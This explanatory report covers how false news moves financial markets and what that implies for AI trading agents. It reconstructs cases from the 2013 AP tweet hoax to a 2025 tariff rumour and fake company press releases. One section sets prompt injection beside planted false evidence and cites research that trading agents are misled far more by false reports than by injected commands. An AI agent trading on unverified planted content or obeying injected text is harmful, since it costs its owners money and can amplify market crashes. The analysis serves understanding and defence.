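# What trading algorithms' reactions to fake news predict about the manipulation of AI market agents

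## How news reaches trading programs and AI agents

Prices in financial markets move on news, including false news, as long as enough traders believe it. Regulators treat deliberately using false news to move a price as market manipulation. In April 2013 hackers took over the Associated Press's Twitter account and posted a false report of explosions at the White House, and US share prices dropped for a few minutes before recovering. Some trading programs could already turn headlines into orders by then. In 2026 brokers began letting ordinary customers use large language models, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, to do the same. This raises the question of how much a false post could move the market when many language models read the same feed and trade on it.

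Planted content here means false text or images that someone publishes to make human or automated traders act on them. The damage it can do depends partly on market mechanics that have changed little since 2013. It also depends on who reads the content and how much money they trade with, which has changed a good deal.

### From headline to price

A headline starts with a news agency, a company issuing a press release, a government office, or anyone with a social media account. Commercial news services stamp each item with a time and a ticker (the short code of the stock concerned) and send it to subscribers in a form that software can parse. Websites copy the item, and other accounts repost it. A program collects items from several feeds, often keeping only a few for each stock. A person or a program then decides to buy or sell and sends the order to a broker. The broker checks that the customer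 has the money or the shares, then passes the order to an exchange or to a dealer that fills small customers' orders. The resulting trade sets a new price, which goes out over data feeds almost at once. Many traders and programs respond to that price without seeing the headline.

At the exchange, orders wait in an order book, which lists the prices at which people are willing to trade and how many shares they would trade at each. The highest price a buyer offers is the bid, the lowest price a seller will accept is the ask, and the gap between them is the spread. A made-up stock, for example, has a bid of $99.99 and an ask of $100.01. Someone who wants to sell it immediately sends a market order, which is filled at the highest bid first and then at the next highest. The table shows the waiting buy orders on a calm day and after some buyers have withdrawn.

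| Calm order book | Thin order book |
|---|---|
| 500 shares at $99.99 | 50 shares at $99.90 |
| 700 shares at $99.98 | 150 shares at $99.50 |
| 800 shares at $99.95 | 300 shares at $98.00 |
| 1,000 shares at $99.90 | 2,000 shares at $95.00 |

In the calm book, an order to sell 2,500 shares (about $250,000 worth) uses up the first three rows and half of the fourth. The last shares sell for $99.90, 0.1% below the starting midpoint of $100. In the thin book, the last shares of the same order sell for $95.00, 5% below the midpoint. Liquidity is how much a trader can buy or sell without moving the price much, and price impact is how much a given amount of net buying or selling changes the price. In this example, the loss of liquidity makes the order's price impact fifty times larger.

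Most of the waiting orders in a busy stock come from market makers, firms that quote both a bid and an ask all day and earn the spread between them. In the calm book, a market maker who buys at $99.99 and sells at $100.01 earns two cents a share. Suppose a headline then appears that would make the share worth $95 if true. A market maker who leaves the old bid in place earns two cents if the headline is false and loses $4.99 if it is true, so the bid breaks even when the chance that the headline is true is about 0.4%, or 1 in 250. If the chance is any higher, the market maker does better to cancel the bid and wait. This calculation is crude, because real market makers hedge and can lower a quote in small steps, but it shows how a false report can empty an order book even though hardly any professional believes it.

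False bad news can also be profitable. A short seller borrows shares, sells them, and later buys shares back to return them, keeping the difference if the price has dropped. Someone who plants a damaging story about a company can therefore profit from it without owning the stock.

### A person, an algorithm and an AI agent

A person reads a handful of headlines and combines them with everything else they know. Reading a headline takes seconds, and deciding what to do about it can take from a few seconds to days. People can also check a story in ways nobody planned, such as phoning a colleague in Washington, noticing that no other outlet carries it, or finding it implausible. They trade their own money or an employer's, and an employer usually has a risk manager watching.

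A news-reading algorithm is a conventional trading program that turns headlines into orders using keywords or sentiment scores (roughly, a count of good words against bad ones), without a language model. Firms use these programs for speed, since they take in a machine-readable feed and can send an order in a small fraction of a second. The only checks they can make are those their programmers wrote in advance, which might include a list of accepted sources or a rule that the price must already be moving the same way. Such a list doesn't help when someone hijacks an accepted account, as happened in 2013. The money generally belongs to a trading firm or a fund with staff who can switch the program off.

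In an AI trading agent, a large language model reads market data and news and decides on orders. Two computer scientists at Texas A&M University, Wang and Saxena (2026), in *Fake News, Real Crashes*, reduce the common design to a function:

π(m, x) = (action, quantity, take-profit price, stop-loss price)

Here m is a snapshot of the market: opening, high, low and closing prices, trading volume, and indicators that the program computes from them. The other input, x, is text, which can include news, social media posts, facts about the company and analysts' comments. The action is buy, sell or hold. The last two outputs are price levels at which a later order closes the position, to lock in a gain or cap a loss. A working agent repeats this process each time a schedule or an alert triggers it. The program fetches fresh data and text and puts them into a prompt with the customer's strategy and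 current holdings. The model writes a decision, and the program converts it into an order. The new holdings go into the next prompt.

One cycle can take seconds or minutes. For the experiments in *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026), Wang and Saxena wrote a 130-line agent built around a single call to a model. Many published designs divide the work instead. The paper reviews 15 academic designs and describes systems in which analyst, researcher, manager and trader agents, each a language model, process the data together. A model produces its answer a fragment of a word at a time, so an agent that needs another's report has to wait until that report is finished, and every search or data request adds a further delay. Wang and Saxena estimate that designs with many calls use thousands of these fragments and take minutes per decision. Elsewhere they write that an agent reasons "in milliseconds",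 which is hard to reconcile with that estimate. Seconds to minutes is more believable for a model reading a page of news. They argue that such a slow agent has already missed the profit in a news item, and that a small, fast agent is therefore the realistic choice for a retail customer. That holds for a customer who wants to trade on breaking news, but the delay doesn't matter to one who wants a portfolio rebalanced every week.

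The model's working time is only part of the delay. An agent that checks the market every morning can be most of a day behind a headline, and one that has to ask permission must wait for its owner to look at a phone. Such agents would have missed the whole 2013 drop and recovery, but they would still see a false story that stays up for hours.

An AI trading agent with a search tool could check a news item far more thoroughly than a keyword program can, for example by looking for a second outlet's report or the company's own statement. Whether it does so depends on how it was built. Wang and Saxena reviewed 15 published designs, and none of the papers described both recording where a news item came from and comparing it with other sources before acting. Commercial products may be better than these research designs. But people do copy the research designs, and the most popular one has more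 than 100,000 stars (users' bookmarks) on the code-sharing site GitHub.

The money behind such an agent often belongs to a private customer, who has no trading desk to step in.

### What brokers offer now

The best-documented service is from Robinhood, a US broker popular with small investors, which opened its platform to AI agents on May 27, 2026 (Robinhood, 2026). Customers connect their own agent through the Model Context Protocol, an open standard that lets AI systems use outside services. The agent trades in a separate account, with only the funds the customer has put there. However, it receives the positions, balances and order history of all the customer's accounts, according to lawyers at Husch Blackwell writing on LexBlog in July 2026. Under its terms, Robinhood does not supervise, monitor or audit these agents, and the customer assumes all risk for their orders.

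By early July, Robinhood's 27.7 million customers had opened more than 70,000 such accounts, The Information reported. On September 29, Robinhood (2026) announced that over 150,000 customers had opened one and that agents were using its tools almost 30 million times a day, or about 200 times per account. Agents also use tools to fetch data, so not every use is an order. The figure mostly suggests that many of these agents work in several steps or check the market very often.

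How much money they control is less certain. On the company's earnings call of October 27, chief executive Vlad Tenev said customers held more than $250 million in agentic accounts, according to a Chinese translation of the call, 金融界's *Robinhood(HOOD.US)Q3电话会* (2026). The translation garbles at least one other number, a cost forecast, so this one may be wrong too. If it is right, agents control around 0.06% of the nearly $400 billion on the platform. The average account then holds at most about $1,700, and probably less, since the count of accounts is a month older than the sum. Tenev also said that these accounts start empty, so some of the 150,000 may never have traded.

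These sums are small for the market as a whole, but about 150 average accounts together hold $250,000, the size of the sale that lowered a thinly traded stock's price by 5% in the made-up order book above. Any near-term danger is more likely in small companies' shares, or in hours when few people trade, than in the big indices. Robinhood already offers round-the-clock weekday trading in hundreds of stocks and funds, and plans to add weekends, pending regulatory review.

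In September Robinhood announced agents built into its own app, for customers who would never set one up themselves. Customers choose among models from several AI companies. One of these models, OpenAI's GPT-Luna, is free to use until the end of the year, which gives many people a reason to choose the same one. For $8 a month the agent can also subscribe to a feed that tracks emerging stories in social media chatter about thousands of US stocks, so an anonymous post could lead to an order in a few steps. Another feature, unreleased at the time of the announcement, will let an agent carry out a standing instruction around the clock.

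Robinhood's built-in agents, however, ask the customer to approve each trade unless the customer turns the setting off. This lets a person review a trade prompted by a headline before the order is placed, though someone who has approved many sensible trades in a row may read the next one less carefully. *Put institutional power to work*, Robinhood's page advertising the built-in agents, carries the same disclaimer that the company does not supervise or audit agents, but the wording still refers to agents from third parties.

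Other brokers have followed Robinhood, though with less public detail. Wang and Saxena name Interactive Brokers and Public.com. Crowdfund Insider's *A New Era of Trading* lists Webull, Public.com and eToro as offering "related services", a phrase that could cover different products. It also notes that the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase announced a service for agents in June. The list does not include the older brokers Schwab and E*TRADE.

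AI advisors, language-model services that recommend or arrange investment decisions for a client, are even harder to count. A general chatbot acts as one whenever someone asks it whether to sell a stock and follows the answer. A Robinhood agent with approvals switched on is close to being one too, and because it can read the customer's other accounts, its advice may affect money it cannot trade. The $250 million is therefore a poor measure of the money that planted content could reach through language models, because it excludes what people trade by hand on a model's advice.

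The public knows very little about how professionals use AI agents. Hedge funds have good reason to keep their methods secret, whereas brokers have a commercial reason to announce how many customers use their agents. Wang and Saxena name two services, RockAlpha and Composer, where agents already manage real capital, but two examples don't show how widespread this is. A fund may use a language model only to summarise news for a human trader, or to produce a score that a conventional program combines with many others. Planted content would matter much less in those cases than in an account where the model decides alone.

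### Planted content, prompt injection and spoofing

Security research on language models has concentrated on a different attack, prompt injection, in which text that the model reads contains orders, such as to ignore its instructions and do something else. A successful injection makes the model stop following its owner's instructions, but planted content can work while the model follows them. If an owner tells an agent to trade on the news and someone publishes a false report that a chief executive has been arrested, the agent is following its instructions when it sells. Wang and Saxena call prompt injection an attack on the control plane (the instructions) and planted content an attack on the data plane (the evidence). In their trials, the trading agent resisted control-plane attacks far better than data-plane attacks.

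A filter for commands hidden in news items will pass a false report, since the report contains none. Wang and Saxena argue that no defence based only on content can separate a false report from a true one of the same form. Provenance, meaning a record of where the item came from and whether its origin is authenticated, can help, as can information from outside the text, such as the state of the market. The two kinds of attack can overlap. In one earlier study they discuss, attackers altered real headlines in ways invisible to people, using look-alike characters and hidden clauses, which changed how sentiment models scored the news. The altered headlines were false evidence rather than commands, but they used the kind of concealment that people associate with prompt injection.

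Planting a story also requires little knowledge or access. Wang and Saxena assume an attacker who has only a public account on a platform such as X, doesn't know the agent's model or prompt, and can't access its systems. By contrast, poisoning a model's training data, or a curated database it retrieves documents from, requires a way to insert text into that material.

Spoofing is a form of trade-based manipulation, an older type in which traders deceive others through their orders. Under US commodities law, as the Husch Blackwell lawyers explain on LexBlog, a trader spoofs by placing an order while planning to cancel it before it is filled. A spoofer might place large buy orders so that others see strong demand, sell to them at the higher price, and then cancel the buy orders. This can also mislead an AI agent through the market data in its prompt, but the spoofer needs a trading account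 and leaves a record of orders at the exchange. Someone who plants a story can move the price without an account or any orders, and needs them only to profit from the move.

The lawyers' main worry about spoofing is that the offence depends on intent, and they see no clear answer to who has that intent when an autonomous agent places and withdraws orders on its own logic. Intent is easier to assign with planted content, because the agent that sells in response to a false story has been deceived, and whoever wrote the story intended the deception.

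## Reconstructing false alarms that moved whole markets

The false Associated Press tweet of April 23, 2013 is still the best-studied case of planted content moving a whole market. Sources agree on most of what happened to prices that afternoon, in places down to the second. They disagree about who sold first, although people often cite the case as proof that trading programs will sell on any alarming headline. Who sold first is the most important detail for anyone using the case as a guide to AI agents.

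### April 23, 2013, minute by minute

The hackers had probably tricked someone at AP into revealing a password. MPR News' *Hackers compromise AP Twitter account* (2013) reports phishing attempts (messages that pose as legitimate to obtain login details) on AP's corporate network before the takeover. A group calling itself the Syrian Electronic Army later claimed responsibility. The account had nearly two million followers. According to Daily Maverick (2013), a Bloomberg spokeswoman said the fake tweet had also appeared on the company's terminals, which professional traders use. Bloomberg had started carrying tweets there earlier that year.

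*Fast Traders Make a Quick Buck* (Baldauf and Mollner, 2016) gives the time of the tweet as 1:07:50 p.m. in New York. The tweet reported two explosions at the White House and an injury to President Obama. Eric Hunsader of the market-data firm Nanex said the first high-frequency firms, which trade by computer at very high speed, took about 15 seconds to react (Gandel, 2013, *Tweet Retreat*). Most of their programs normally respond to new data within thousandths of a second.

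Then prices fell for about two minutes. *Associated Press Twitter Account Suspended after Hacking* (Silverstein, 2013) reports that the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large US companies, fell 1%, from 14,697.15 at 1:08 to 14,548.58 at 1:10. The broader S&P 500 index lost 14 points and reached 1,563.03, according to Newsday. Newsday also reports that the whole episode lasted about five seconds, but every other timeline contradicts this. Baldauf and Mollner found that in Toronto, a fund that tracks the S&P 500 fell by 0.95% in just over two minutes.

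The futures market moved by a similar amount. The e-mini, a futures contract that follows the S&P 500, fell from 1573 to 1557 and returned to 1573 in five minutes. Bryan Durkin of the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME), where the e-mini trades, gave these figures a week after the hoax to a committee of traders and exchange officials at the US futures regulator (transcript in CFTC, 2013). Oil also fell and recovered, and the yield on 10-year US government bonds dipped as traders moved money somewhere safer.

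At 1:10:02 an AP reporter tweeted that hackers had taken over the account. Four seconds later a correspondent in the White House basement posted that the account looked hacked. Prices began to recover at about that time, 132 seconds after the false tweet. AP issued a formal statement at 1:12, and by 1:13 the Dow was back near its starting level. Both indices closed up 1%, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Stocks surge after fake tweet scare*.

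### How much the market lost, and who paid

Reports of the Dow's fall range from 143 points (Christian Science Monitor) to "more than 150" (Associated Press, 2013). The Monitor has it falling from 14,697 to 14,554, while Silverstein's two readings are nearly 149 points apart. Small differences in the readings can explain the range. A starting level only two points higher than Silverstein's would put his fall above 150, and the Monitor's low is about five points higher than his.

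The dollar figures vary more. The most common is $136.5 billion, from Reuters. According to International Business Times, it comes from a fall of 0.93% in an index whose companies were worth about $14.6 trillion. On that basis, each point of the S&P 500 was worth roughly $9 billion, so small disagreements about the index's low produce large differences in the dollar figure. WatersTechnology's *2013 Review* gives $121 billion, or about 13 points. Scott O'Malia, the commissioner who chaired the CFTC meeting, cited 11 points and $100 billion, which also works out to about $9 billion a point. The $140 billion in The Fiscal Times' *How One Phony Tweet Caused Market-Wide Chaos* looks like Reuters' figure rounded up.

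These sums are all changes in value on paper, calculated by multiplying the fall in price by the number of shares in existence. Nobody traded the great majority of these shares during those minutes, and a pension fund that made no trades between 1:07 and 1:13 lost no money.

The amount that sellers could have lost was far smaller. Reuters counted 260,000 e-mini contracts traded between 1:09 and 1:12, about 13% of a normal day's volume, according to ForexLive's *Massive trade volumes on hacked Twitter flash crash* (2013). One index point is worth $50 per contract, so the full 16-point fall was worth $800 per contract. If all 260,000 contracts had traded at the very bottom, sellers would have received $208 million less than at the price before the tweet. The true figure must be well below that, because contracts traded all the way down and back up. The $208 million covers only one product,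 though a very heavily traded one, and is less than a five-hundredth of the headline number.

The people who lost money had sold near the bottom. At the meeting, Bart Chilton, another CFTC commissioner, pointed to customers with stop-loss orders, which sell automatically once the price falls to a set level. In *Meltdown Moments* (Chilton, 2013), he thought high-frequency traders had probably made money in both directions, while others "got caught" and couldn't get back in. Hunsader expected mutual funds and other slow traders to bear the losses, which he compared to paper cuts.

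Baldauf and Mollner show that slower market makers also bought at outdated prices, but their study values every trade at the 1:10:00 price, just before the rebound. A market maker who bought on the way down and held for three more minutes would have recovered most or all of that loss.

Anyone who knew the tweet was false could have profited from it. A trader who sold 1,000 e-minis and bought them back ten points lower would have made $500,000 while accounting for less than 1% of the contracts traded. There is no evidence that the hackers did this. Evelyn Fuhrer, a member of the committee, thought the people who profited were probably not the hackers.

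### Who or what sold

The best-known explanation is that a news-reading algorithm started the selling when it found words such as "explosion" and "White House" together in a source it accepted. *Hoax Shows Growth in Algorithmic Trading* (Rogow, 2013) reported this explanation two weeks later. Programmers and traders told Rogow the firm behind the program could have been quite small. One programmer thought any computer science student could have written it in less than a day, and a software executive said trying out a trading idea now cost about $10,000 instead of $1 million. The firm would only have needed enough orders to set off larger programs that follow price momentum.

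Such tools did exist. Dow Jones and Thomson Reuters sold news feeds that scored individual words for sentiment, and since 2009 the software company Streambase had let trading firms feed tweets into their programs, as Gandel reports. But Rogow presents the keyword program as a known fact without naming a firm or citing any order data, and regulators had not identified anyone by then.

The delay also suggests that a fast program wasn't responsible. Keith Fishe, a member of the CFTC's committee, said that the gap between the tweet and the trade that moved the market was too long for a program that reads and trades automatically. Another member, Larry Tabb, said that computers routinely traded on paid news feeds but that few firms yet traded on tweets, because the text was unstructured and it was hard to know who was writing. He expected that the same false report on a paid feed would have caused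 a much more severe reaction. Still, a 15-second delay doesn't rule out every program. An inexpensive one might have checked Twitter only every so often, or waited for the price to start moving.

Rogow's most useful detail for judging AI agents is that some traders missed the crash entirely because their software compared the AP tweet with dozens of other signals, including reports from other verified sources, where people were tweeting from and moves in the wider market. When nothing confirmed the tweet, the programs shut themselves off. Simple software in 2013 could already use corroboration, which means acting on a claim only after an independent source confirms it.

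There is stronger evidence that fast traders withdrew their quotes. Baldauf and Mollner used Toronto Stock Exchange records that show the time of each trade to the second and usually the brokerage firms on both sides. They scored each firm's speed by its share of the first trades after a price moved to a new level that morning. Then they counted how many of each firm's waiting orders other traders filled after the tweet.

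In the half minute around the tweet, a fast firm's waiting orders traded about 12 fewer lots a second than a slow firm's, after allowing for each firm's normal activity. (A lot is usually 100 shares.) From 1:08:10 to 1:10:00, they traded about 46 more lots a second than a slow firm's. Fast firms probably cancelled their quotes, left slower firms to buy at the old prices, and came back with lower bids. They pulled back even in stocks whose price never moved, which suggests that they cancelled first and worked out afterwards which stocks the news affected. The market maker's calculation in the previous section would predict this behaviour.

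This evidence has limits. Of the 90 firms in the sample, 86 had speed scores in the bottom fifth of the range and only two were in the top fifth, so the results for fast trading depend on very few firms. Each firm also handles orders for many clients, some fast and some slow.

The evidence for the American markets is less direct, and witnesses gave different accounts. Hunsader said that 20% of the market's trading volume vanished within 20 seconds, faster than in the flash crash of 2010. Durkin told the CFTC meeting that there was "a great deal of liquidity" in the e-mini throughout and that the price fell step by step without a gap. He had an interest in describing his own exchange as orderly, but CME's automatic trading pause, which responds to sudden price gaps, never triggered. Both accounts could be true if quotes disappeared for some seconds and then returned at lower prices, as they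 did in Toronto.

When quotes are withdrawn, each sale moves the price further, but somebody still has to sell. Hunsader thought that people made the first trades and that computers trained to follow the market then sold too. Brown, in *Twitter caused the Stock Market to Crash! (not really)*, argues that traders in the old trading pits would also have sold on such news, but more slowly. In Brown's charts, selling in the e-mini starts about two minutes after the tweet, which is late even for a human, though the timings are only to the minute. Michael Gorham, who had spent 18 years at CME, recalled that rumours of the president's assassination used to go round a couple of times a year. The timing and traders' experience make human selling plausible, but this is an inference made without records of who placed the orders.

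The most likely account combines these explanations. Some people, and perhaps a crude program or two, sold because of the tweet. Fast firms pulled their quotes at around the same time. Programs that follow momentum then sold because the price was falling, which required no information about the White House. Public data probably can't show whether the selling or the cancelling came first. Hunsader puts the first reaction of fast firms at about 1:08:05, and the first window in Baldauf and Mollner's study closes only five seconds later.

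The CFTC had the power to find out more. Chilton said it was examining 28 futures contracts over a five-minute period, according to The Hill's *Markets watchdog*. Miedema reported in *Speed traders eyed after Twitter hack attack* that the CFTC's chairman, Gary Gensler, responded publicly by promising progress on a discussion paper about automated trading.

### Starting a crash and making it worse

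Researchers could separate the cause of a crash three years earlier from its amplifiers because they had records that showed who was trading. On May 6, 2010, the e-mini fell 5.1% in 13 minutes and then rose 6.4% in the next 23. No false report set off this original "flash crash", a steep fall that largely reverses within minutes or an hour. *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2010) used data that included the buyer's and seller's account numbers for every e-mini trade that day and on the three days before. All four authors had worked for the CFTC as employees or contractors.

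According to the official report, a mutual fund company started a program at 2:32 p.m. to sell 75,000 e-minis, worth about $4.1 billion. The program was set to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price. By 2:45 buyers' waiting orders had shrunk to less than 1% of their level that morning. The exchange then paused trading for five seconds, after which prices steadied and began to recover. More than 20,000 trades in individual stocks and funds, many of them from ordinary customers' orders, went through at prices at least 60% away from those of a few minutes earlier.

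Kirilenko and colleagues sorted 15,422 trading accounts by behaviour and classed 16 of them as high-frequency traders. They found almost no difference between how these 16 responded to price changes during the fall and how they had responded on the previous days. The peer-reviewed version, *The flash crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2017), reports the same result. As a group, the 16 rarely held a net position of more than 4,000 contracts, while investors who were reducing their holdings sold a net 83,599 contracts during the fall. The fast traders therefore did not start the crash, and they would not have held enough contracts to stop it.

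High-frequency traders did make the fall worse. On ordinary days they placed about 34% of the orders that bought immediately at the asking price, but 58% of those that used up the last 100 contracts before the price moved up, and the pattern for selling was nearly the same. In a calm market this only brings a small price change forward by a few milliseconds, but when prices are falling it uses up the remaining bids sooner, and slower market makers respond by withdrawing.

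Near the bottom, fast traders were also selling mostly to one another. In about 14 seconds they traded more than 27,000 contracts, 49% of all volume, while their combined position changed by about 200. Kirilenko and colleagues call this a "hot potato" effect. High volume is therefore poor evidence that a market is liquid. The effect probably also sped up the original sale, since a program that aims for 9% of volume sells faster when volume rises, whoever is trading.

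In both 2010 and 2013, the speed of trading affected how far prices fell more than whether they fell. The mutual fund company would still have been selling $4.1 billion of futures in 2010 without high-frequency traders, though prices would probably have fallen less. In 2013, even with no fast traders in the market, a trusted source would still have reported that the president was injured, and people would have been ready to act on the report.

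Nobody has published a comparable study of the 2013 AP hoax. This may be because the CFTC cut off academic access to the relevant data, which Kirilenko and colleagues say happened after their first results came out. The news story they cite for this appeared on April 24, 2013, the day after the hoax.

A five-second trading pause was enough to end the 2010 fall, when there was no bad news and buyers only needed a moment to return. In 2013, the price recovered when a reporter said the tweet was false. If the correction had taken ten minutes, a pause of a few seconds would have given buyers little reason to come back.

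### False alarms since 2013

On May 22, 2023, a fake photograph of black smoke beside the Pentagon, apparently made with an AI image generator, spread on Twitter through accounts with paid verification badges, including one that posed as a Bloomberg news feed. The S&P 500 slipped by about 0.3% and recovered within minutes, and the local fire department said there had been no explosion. The supposed event was much like the one in 2013, but the fall was about a third as large. The obvious difference is that the 2013 report came from the hijacked account of a major news agency. The two events were also ten years apart, so the comparison is weak evidence that the source explains the smaller fall.

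On January 9, 2024, hackers took over the X account of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US stock markets, and posted that it had approved the first funds holding bitcoin directly. Traders expected that decision the same week. According to US prosecutors, bitcoin rose by more than $1,000 after the post and fell by more than $2,000 after the SEC corrected it. With bitcoin at around $47,000, those moves were about 2% and 4%. Gensler, who by then chaired the SEC, announced the hack from his own account about 15 minutes after the false post. The SEC approved the funds the next day.

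Of these false alarms, only this one is known to have led to a conviction. An Alabama man pleaded guilty to helping the hackers take over the phone number linked to the account, and in May 2025 a judge sentenced him to 14 months in prison. The charge was conspiracy to commit identity theft and fraud involving access to accounts, not market manipulation. The authorities caught him through the break-in, and a hoaxer who posts from an ordinary account leaves no such trail. Neither the Pentagon image nor the most expensive false alarm so far required hacking.

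The false report of a tariff pause came on April 7, 2025, after several days of steep market losses over President Trump's new tariffs. At about 8:30 a.m. a Fox News interviewer asked Kevin Hassett, Trump's economic adviser, whether the president would consider a 90-day pause. Hassett answered only that the president would decide. NPR's *How a false X post about pausing tariffs* (2025) describes what followed. At around 10:11 an X account called Hammer Capital, with just over 1,100 followers and a paid badge, posted that Trump was considering a pause for every country except China. About a minute later traders were cheering on the floor of the New York Stock Exchange. Then "Walter Bloomberg", an account with more than 850,000 followers and no connection to Bloomberg News, repeated the claim. CNBC put it in an on-screen banner, and Reuters published a headline citing CNBC.

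The S&P 500 rose by more than 7% and then lost nearly all of that gain, according to *False report of Trump considering a 90-day tariff pause* (Roberts, 2025). Dow Jones Market Data put the swing in market value between 10:08 and 10:18 at $2.4 trillion, about 18 times the figure usually cited for the 2013 false alarm. That period starts three minutes before the first known post, so either someone had spread the claim earlier or part of the rise had another cause. According to PolitiFact's timeline, CNBC's correspondent reported the White House's denial at 10:33, 15 minutes after the $2.4 trillion swing.

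It is not clear that anyone planted this story. The person behind Hammer Capital told reporters that the information came from "trading desks" and wouldn't elaborate. WCCB Charlotte's *Bogus report on tariff pause briefly lifted markets*, an AP story, describes the claim as an apparent misreading of the Hassett interview. The role of computers is also uncertain. Wealth Professional's *Fake headline sends Wall Street into US$2.4 trillion whiplash* cites The Wall Street Journal for the view that the headlines triggered high-frequency trading, but gives no supporting data.

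Much of the difference in size from 2013 must come from the subject, tariffs, which directly affected the profits of most large companies. Investors were desperate for relief. The claim was also believable, and two days later Trump did announce a 90-day pause for most countries.

The way the claim spread probably mattered as well. At the CFTC meeting in 2013, Fuhrer had said that the market "got lucky", because only one source carried the false report and anyone watching several feeds could see that. She expected a different result if several news organisations had reported the same thing. In 2025 CNBC and Reuters both did, apparently without any attacker arranging it. A trader or AI agent with a rule to wait for a second outlet would have found one. But Reuters had taken the claim from CNBC, which would not say where it got it, though the most likely origin is X. The rule works only if the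 trader or agent also checks whether the second report is independent of the first.

The table compares these cases with the 2010 crash, which involved no false report. The last two columns separate the causal links in each case that have direct evidence from those that people have inferred or cannot establish.

| Case | Channel | Price move | Duration | Documented | Inferred or unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
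| Flash crash, May 6, 2010 | None; a large automated sale | E-mini down 5.1% | 36 minutes | The sale; fast traders' part in amplifying the fall; the pause before the recovery | How deep the fall would have been without fast traders |
| AP tweet, April 23, 2013 | Hijacked account of a news agency | Dow and S&P 500 down about 1% | About 5 minutes | Times of the tweet and corrections; prices; cancelled quotes in Toronto | Who sold first; role of keyword programs; momentum selling |
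| Pentagon image, May 22, 2023 | Fake photograph shared by accounts with paid badges | S&P 500 down about 0.3% | Minutes | The image, its spread and the denial | Who made it and why; who sold; how much of the fall it caused |
| SEC account, January 9, 2024 | Hijacked account of a regulator | Bitcoin up about 2%, then down about 4% | About 15 minutes to the first correction | The break-in; one accomplice's guilt; the price moves | Who traded on the post; whether the hackers profited |
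| Tariff headline, April 7, 2025 | Small X account, then a large one, CNBC and Reuters | S&P 500 up more than 7%, then back | Under half an hour | Most of the chain of posts and broadcasts; the denial | Whether anyone planted it; CNBC's source; role of trading programs |

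## Tracing fake press releases and filings to the people who planted them

Hoaxes about a single company are easier to solve than false alarms that affect the whole market. Most of the money to be made from a false report about one company is in that company's shares and options, and brokers keep records of who traded them. After a false report about the White House, a hoaxer could profit from any of thousands of shares, funds and futures. Single-company hoaxes also cause far larger price moves. Fake press releases and tweets have cut single companies' share prices by between 16% and 59%, while US shares fell about 1% after the Associated Press hoax.

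### Fake bad news

On August 25, 2000, Mark Jakob, a 23-year-old student, used a fake press release to make shares of Emulex, a Californian technology company, lose more than half their value in 16 minutes. A week earlier he had sold 3,000 Emulex shares short at about $80, and the price had since risen above $113, leaving him down more than $97,000. Jakob had recently worked for Internet Wire, a company that distributes press releases. From a computer at his community college, he e-mailed Internet Wire under a false name and asked it to issue the release on Emulex's behalf. The release stated that the chief executive had resigned, that the SEC was investigating the company's accounts, and that Emulex would revise a reported profit to a loss.

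Internet Wire published the fake Emulex release at 9:30 a.m. At 10:13 a news service ran a headline based on it, and the share price fell from $103.94 to $43. Nasdaq halted trading at 10:29, after Emulex told the exchange that the release was false, and the shares closed that day at $105.75. The SEC (2000) dates the crash from the headline, 43 minutes after the release, so most traders apparently either didn't read Internet Wire or didn't act on it until a news service repeated the story. The release may have done some damage before then, since the price was already about $9 lower than the day before.

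Jakob closed his short position just before the halt, bought 3,500 shares minutes later, and sold those after the weekend. He made about $241,000. Investigators traced the release within a few hours, according to News On 6. Investors lost nearly $110 million, according to the San Mateo Daily Journal, which is about a twentieth of the $2.2 billion that Emulex lost in market value. The SEC's *Defendant in Emulex Hoax Sentenced* (2001) reports that a judge sentenced Jakob to 44 months in prison. He also had to give up about $353,000, which was more than he had made because it included the losses he had avoided through the hoax, plus interest. On top of that, he had to pay a civil penalty of $102,642.

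James Craig, a trader in Dunragit, Scotland, caused steep falls in two companies' share prices but made almost no profit. In January 2013 he set up Twitter accounts imitating Muddy Waters and Citron Research, two well-known research firms. He used the fake Muddy Waters account to claim falsely that the US Department of Justice was investigating Audience, a maker of noise-suppression technology. The shares fell 28%, from $12.35 to $8.87, and Nasdaq halted trading. The next day he used the fake Citron account to claim that the drug company Sarepta Therapeutics had doctored its trial results, and its shares fell 16%. Both prices recovered once the fraud came to light.

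Craig tried to buy near the bottom and sell after the recovery, but he traded too late. He made $9 on Audience and about $88 on Sarepta, according to the legal blog SEC Actions, while investors who sold at the depressed prices lost about $1.5 million. He later tweeted under aliases that the authorities would have trouble finding the culprit. The SEC (2015) charged him almost three years after the fake tweets, and a grand jury also indicted him for securities fraud (U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California, *Scottish Citizen Indicted For Twitter-Based Stock Manipulation Scheme*). The civil case ended with an order to pay $217 (SEC, *Court Enters Final Judgment Against James Alan Craig*, 2019).

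### Fake takeover bids and small rumours

A takeover bid usually offers well above the market price, so a false one makes shares jump. On May 14, 2015, a firm calling itself PTG Capital Partners filed an offer for the cosmetics company Avon on EDGAR, the SEC's public database of company filings. Fox Business' *SEC Sues Over Alleged Hoax Avon Buyout Bid* gives the offer as $18.75 a share, 181% above the market price. Avon's shares rose only 20%. If traders had been certain of the bid, the price would have risen by nearly 181%, so they seem, very roughly, to have given it about a one-in-nine chance.

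The SEC (2015) traced the filing to an internet address in Sofia, Bulgaria. A Bulgarian trader, Nedko Nedev, controlled a US brokerage account that held Avon contracts for difference, which pay out the change in a share's price without the holder owning the share. The contracts had been losing value for months, and according to the SEC (2015), Nedev sold almost half of them during the spike, making about $5,000 more than he otherwise would have. The complaint linked his account and a second one to two earlier hoaxes, a false press release about the insurer Tower Group in 2014 and a false filing about Rocky Mountain Chocolate Factory in 2012. Tower's shares rose 32% and Rocky Mountain's rose 4.6%, according to CNNMoney's *SEC sues over Avon, Rocky Mountain stock hoax* (2015). The two accounts made just over $20,000 from Tower.

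A court froze both accounts, which held about $2 million, three weeks after the Avon filing. Bulgarian authorities arrested Nedev the following March on US criminal charges, as the SEC's *Bulgarian Defendant in Avon Stock Manipulation Action Arrested in Criminal Case* (2016) reports. The civil case ended in 2020. The SEC won a default judgment against Nedev with a $470,000 penalty, and the companies that owned the two accounts agreed to pay $1 million in penalties (SEC, 2020). The SEC dropped its claims against PTG Capital Partners because no such firm existed.

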